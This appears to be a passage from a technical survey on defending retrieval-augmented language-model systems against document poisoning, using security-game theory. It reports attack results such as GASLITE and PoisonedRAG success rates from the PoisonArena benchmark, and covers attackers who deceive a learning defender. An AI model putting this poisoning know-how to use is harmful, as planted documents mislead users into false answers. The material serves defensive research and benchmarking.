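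Randomizing can still make sense despite the theorem. In nearly all games, the leader can get almost the full payoff by moving slightly away from the point where the follower is indifferent, as when it plays Up 49% of the time. But a leader who stays very close to that point depends on the follower noticing a tiny difference in payoffs.

Zero-sum games are an exception because every optimal commitment in them is stable. This does not contradict the theorem, since randomly drawn payoffs have zero probability of being exactly opposed. The strict-and-lenient filter is also stable, since its two tied poisons cause the same loss. The theorem does not strictly apply to security games either, because their payoffs depend only on the target and whether it is covered, so they are not independent draws. Bulinski and colleagues still extend their warning to security games.

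### Attackers who make mistakes

Quantal response is the standard model of a player who usually picks better actions but sometimes picks worse ones. If action $j$ gives the attacker an expected payoff of $U_j$, the attacker chooses it with probability

$$\sigma_j=\frac{e^{\lambda U_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ measures how reliably the attacker picks the better action. At $\lambda=0$ the choice is completely random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches an exact best response. Two equally good actions get the same probability at every $\lambda$. An indifferent quantal follower in Conitzer and Sandholm's game therefore plays Left half the time, so the leader gets 2.5 instead of 3.5.

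In a zero-sum game, the attacker's mistakes can only help the designer, because the policy already limits the harm from the attacker's most harmful response. Mistakes can hurt a designer who relies on deterrence, because an attacker may plant a document even when doing so is slightly unprofitable. The table shows the designer's average loss in the inspection example.

| Share of time inspecting | Attacker as estimated | Attacker gains 1.1 instead of 1 | Quantal attacker, $\lambda=10$ |
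|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 70% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Inspecting 70% of the time instead of 51% adds 0.04 to the loss if the model is right about the attacker, and prevents much larger losses if it is wrong.

In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) describe planning for a quantal attacker as this kind of insurance. In their game, a defender places decoys on a computer network and an attacker chooses which machine to attack. They compared the usual Stackelberg policy with one designed for a quantal attacker, using networks of 8 and 16 machines and two versions of a standard severity score for software flaws. In each of the four resulting games, they tried six assumed values of $\lambda$ against six true values, and the quantal policy did better in all 144 combinations.

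The gains in the main 16-machine game were small, between 0.03 and 0.49 on payoffs of about −77. The two policies placed decoys on nearly the same machines, so the difference came from ties. Under the Stackelberg policy, five machines were equally attractive to the attacker, and the policy's expected payoff depended on the attacker choosing the one that suited the defender. A quantal attacker spreads attacks over all five. With the other severity score, nine machines were tied, and some were far more valuable to the defender than others. The Stackelberg policy's expected payoff was then −63, but its actual payoff was about −80, while the quantal policy got about −66 against the attacker it was designed for.

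The abstract reports gains of 46% to 175%, but these come from tests with rescaled payoffs. These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where zero is set on the payoff scale.

The quantal policy's protection also extended to attackers who did not follow the quantal formula. Rahman and colleagues tested one fixed quantal policy against 18 attackers. It beat the Stackelberg policy against 12, roughly tied against two and lost by 0.12 to 0.24 against four. Three of those four chose an exact best response most of the time and a random target otherwise. The fourth chose the best response to a defender who places decoys uniformly at random. But the model covers only a single interaction, so its attackers cannot learn.

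Poisoners can make mistakes too. The PoisonedRAG attack, for example, did worse when it used the retriever's parameters than when it didn't. But an attacker with a language model can write many documents and test them on a copy of the system, which should make $\lambda$ larger. A designer should leave a margin wherever an attacker's mistake could raise the loss, and should not count on mistakes to lower it.

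### Misleading a designer who learns from attacks

A designer who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs could try to estimate them from past attacks. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows how an attacker can exploit this by choosing targets as if they had different payoffs.

In their example, one guard protects two targets, A and B. A successful attack on either harms the defender by 1, but the attacker gains 3 from A and only 1 from B. A defender who knows these values guards A three quarters of the time and B the rest, so the attacker gains 0.75 on average from either target. Ties are broken in the defender's favour, so the attacker chooses A, and the defender loses 0.25 on average.

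Now suppose the attacker behaves as if both targets were worth 1. The defender believes this and guards each target half the time. The attacker can then attack A without revealing the deception, because an attacker who valued both targets equally might also choose A. The attacker's gain doubles to 1.5 and the defender's loss doubles to 0.5.

The same could happen to a company that assigns reviewers based on where they found poison before. An attacker who mainly cares about one topic could plant documents in other topics until the company spreads its reviewers' time more evenly.

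Gan and colleagues prove that the attacker can always do best by leading the defender to a maximin policy, which limits the defender's worst-case loss. The defender could have calculated that policy without knowing anything about the attacker, so the learning achieves nothing. However, the deception can't push the defender below the maximin guarantee. In a zero-sum game, the maximin policy is already the best one, so the attacker gains nothing by lying.

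A defender can discourage the deception by committing to how the estimates will affect the policy. In the example, the defender could guard B 49% of the time instead of 50% after concluding that the targets are equally attractive. An attacker who keeps pretending must then attack B and gains only 0.51, less than the 0.75 from behaving honestly. Gan and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the best such rule when the list of possible attackers is finite. They measure a rule by the share of the honest payoff that it preserves in the worst case.

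In randomly generated games, ignoring the deception usually made little difference. The difference was large when the possible attackers included one whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, because every other attacker then had someone useful to imitate. The best rule sometimes recovered nearly all of the payoff the defender would have received without deception.

These results leave out what the attacker loses while the defender is learning, and are based on the assumption that the attacker keeps up the pretence afterwards. An attacker could lose an account each time it plants decoy poison in a company wiki, but would lose very little by doing so on the open web.

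### What online learning guarantees

A designer can also learn which policies work without trying to identify the attacker. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender over $T$ rounds, where the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one attacks can change every round.

Their guarantee concerns regret, which is how much more the defender would have earned against the same sequence of attackers by using the best single policy in every round. Expected regret over $T$ rounds grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so the average per round shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general.

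If the defender always plays the best policy against the attackers seen so far, an adversary can predict the next policy and repeatedly choose attackers against which it performs badly. Regret can then grow in proportion to $T$. Chen and colleagues avoid this by adding random noise to the record of past attackers before calculating each new policy.

The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. If the defender learns each attacker's type after the round, their bound on expected regret is

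$$4CF\sqrt{K(F+1)T},$$

where $C$ is the largest number of attackers per round, $F$ is the largest number of targets each can attack, and $K$ is the number of attacker types. With one attacker, one target per attack and three types, average regret is at most 1.36 after a year of weekly rounds. Payoffs in this case run from −1 to 1, so regret could never exceed 2 per round anyway. The bound falls to 0.51 after a year of daily rounds and to 0.10 after 10,000 rounds.

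The method also requires the defender to know the payoffs of every attacker type, and the attackers to respond optimally to each round's policy, with ties broken in the defender's favour. The model doesn't cover an attacker who fakes responses, as in the 2019 example. A second version needs only the number of attacks on each target, but this count must include successful attacks. A retrieval designer usually knows only about the poisoned documents that someone has found, and the most successful ones are the least likely to be found.

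### Several attackers with different false answers

A question worth attacking often attracts more than one attacker. *PoisonArena* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which several attackers want the system to give different false answers to the same question. In the main tests, each attacker planted five documents per question, and the system retrieved five in total. The attackers did not know about one another. The tests used Natural Questions and Llama 3 8B, and the next table shows how often the final answer contained each attacker's claim. TrustRAG is the clustering filter that the adaptive system described earlier could switch on.

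| Attack | Alone | With rivals | Alone, against TrustRAG | With rivals, against TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 58% | 80% | 45% |
| PoisonedRAG, with retriever access | 84% | 12% | 34% | 7% |
| PoisonedRAG, without it | 74% | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| CorpusPoison | 41% | 6% | 20% | 5% |
| ContentPoison | 36% | 1% | 8% | 2% |
| GARAG | 7% | 1% | 5% | 1% |

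Most attacks that worked well alone nearly failed in competition, and the order of strength changed for some. AdvDecoding was much weaker than the version of PoisonedRAG without retriever access when each acted alone, but slightly stronger against rivals. GASLITE stayed strong mainly because its documents ranked so high. They filled more than 99% of the top five places even with rivals present, compared with 18% for the stronger version of PoisonedRAG.

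The ranking also depended on how users worded their questions. When Chen and colleagues tested the attacks on new wordings, PoisonedRAG with retriever access was the best attack when used alone, at 87%, but fell to 7% when competing with other attacks. The version without retriever access fell from 73% to 12%.

An attacker who moves second can benefit from seeing a rival's documents. ContentPoison succeeded on 10% of questions when it ran at the same time as CorpusPoison, on none when it went first, and on 40% when it went second. These percentages come from only 20 questions, because the attack takes so much computing time. Going second did not help any other attack overcome GASLITE.

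Competition between attackers does not necessarily help the designer. Each success rate measures how often the system gave that attacker's own claim, not how often it gave any false answer. If poisoned texts fill all five places, the user may be misled whichever attacker wins. A designer who counts any false answer as harm is then no longer in a zero-sum game with any one attacker.

Rivalry between attackers should help more when the system answers from each passage separately and takes a vote. Suppose two genuine passages support the right answer and three are planted. If the planted passages agree, their answer wins 3–2. If they support three different false answers, each gets one vote and the right answer wins with two. A designer can't rely on this, since attackers who want the same answer act like one attacker with a larger poison budget.

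The table also gives a reason to test defences against the strongest available attack. TrustRAG reduced one version of PoisonedRAG from 74% to 5%, but GASLITE only from 87% to 80%. If both attacks target the same question, GASLITE will probably decide the answer.

### Attackers who see only part of the policy

Attackers in published work often know much less than a Stackelberg follower does. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), the attacker knows the target questions but uses no information about the retriever or the language model, and plants one document per question. A defence can look good because the attacker knows so little, as happened with the reranker that Yang and colleagues tested.

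Reputation is the usual argument for assuming that the attacker knows the probabilities. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) explains that a defender who acts repeatedly can become known for a particular mixed strategy. It also notes that earlier researchers had questioned this and studied attackers who make only a few observations or none. Anyone who watches for long enough can see airport patrols, but a retrieval filter's decisions are visible mainly to people who submit documents and check whether the system uses them.

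In a zero-sum game, the designer's best policy is the same whether or not the attacker can see it. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) extends part of this result to security games that are not zero-sum. If the attacker can strike only one target, and any patrol that can cover a group of targets can also cover any subset of them, the best policy to commit to is also an equilibrium policy when both sides choose at once. The result often fails when the attacker can strike several targets.

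Even when the policy is the same, its effect can depend on who sees it. In the inspection example, the designer inspects about half the time whether or not the attacker can observe this, but loses 0.1 if the attacker can and 0.2 if not. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* also proposes a model in which the attacker sees the policy with probability $p$. Applied to the inspection example, it gives the designer a loss of

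$$\max(0.2-p,\;0.1)$$

in the best equilibrium. A 10% chance of being observed is therefore enough for the full benefit of commitment. If the designer secretly stopped inspecting, an observant attacker would notice and plant a document. A 10% chance of losing 1 in this way cancels out the 0.1 saved on inspections, so the designer has nothing to gain by stopping. An attacker who can't see the policy can work this out and stays away too.

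This partly answers the worry that Kim and colleagues' conservative assumption is too strong when audits are meant to deter. Some attackers can be unaware of the audits as long as the designer has enough reason to keep doing them. Occasionally publishing a count of inspected documents might be sufficient if outsiders can verify it.

An attacker might instead learn part of the random draw, for example by noticing which topic the reviewers are reading this week. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) models attackers who see whether a few targets are protected. The best policy in a basic security game is easy to compute without leaks, but leaks make a key step in the standard method NP-hard.

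In the corpus with three topics, suppose the attacker learns the week's draw with probability $\pi$. Under the random policy that is best when the draw never leaks, the attacker gains 3.75 if the draw stays secret and 7.5 on average if it leaks, so the expected gain is $3.75+3.75\pi$. Always reviewing the top topic limits the gain to 6. The random policy therefore remains best until the chance of a leak reaches 60%, and above that the reviewers should always read the top topic.
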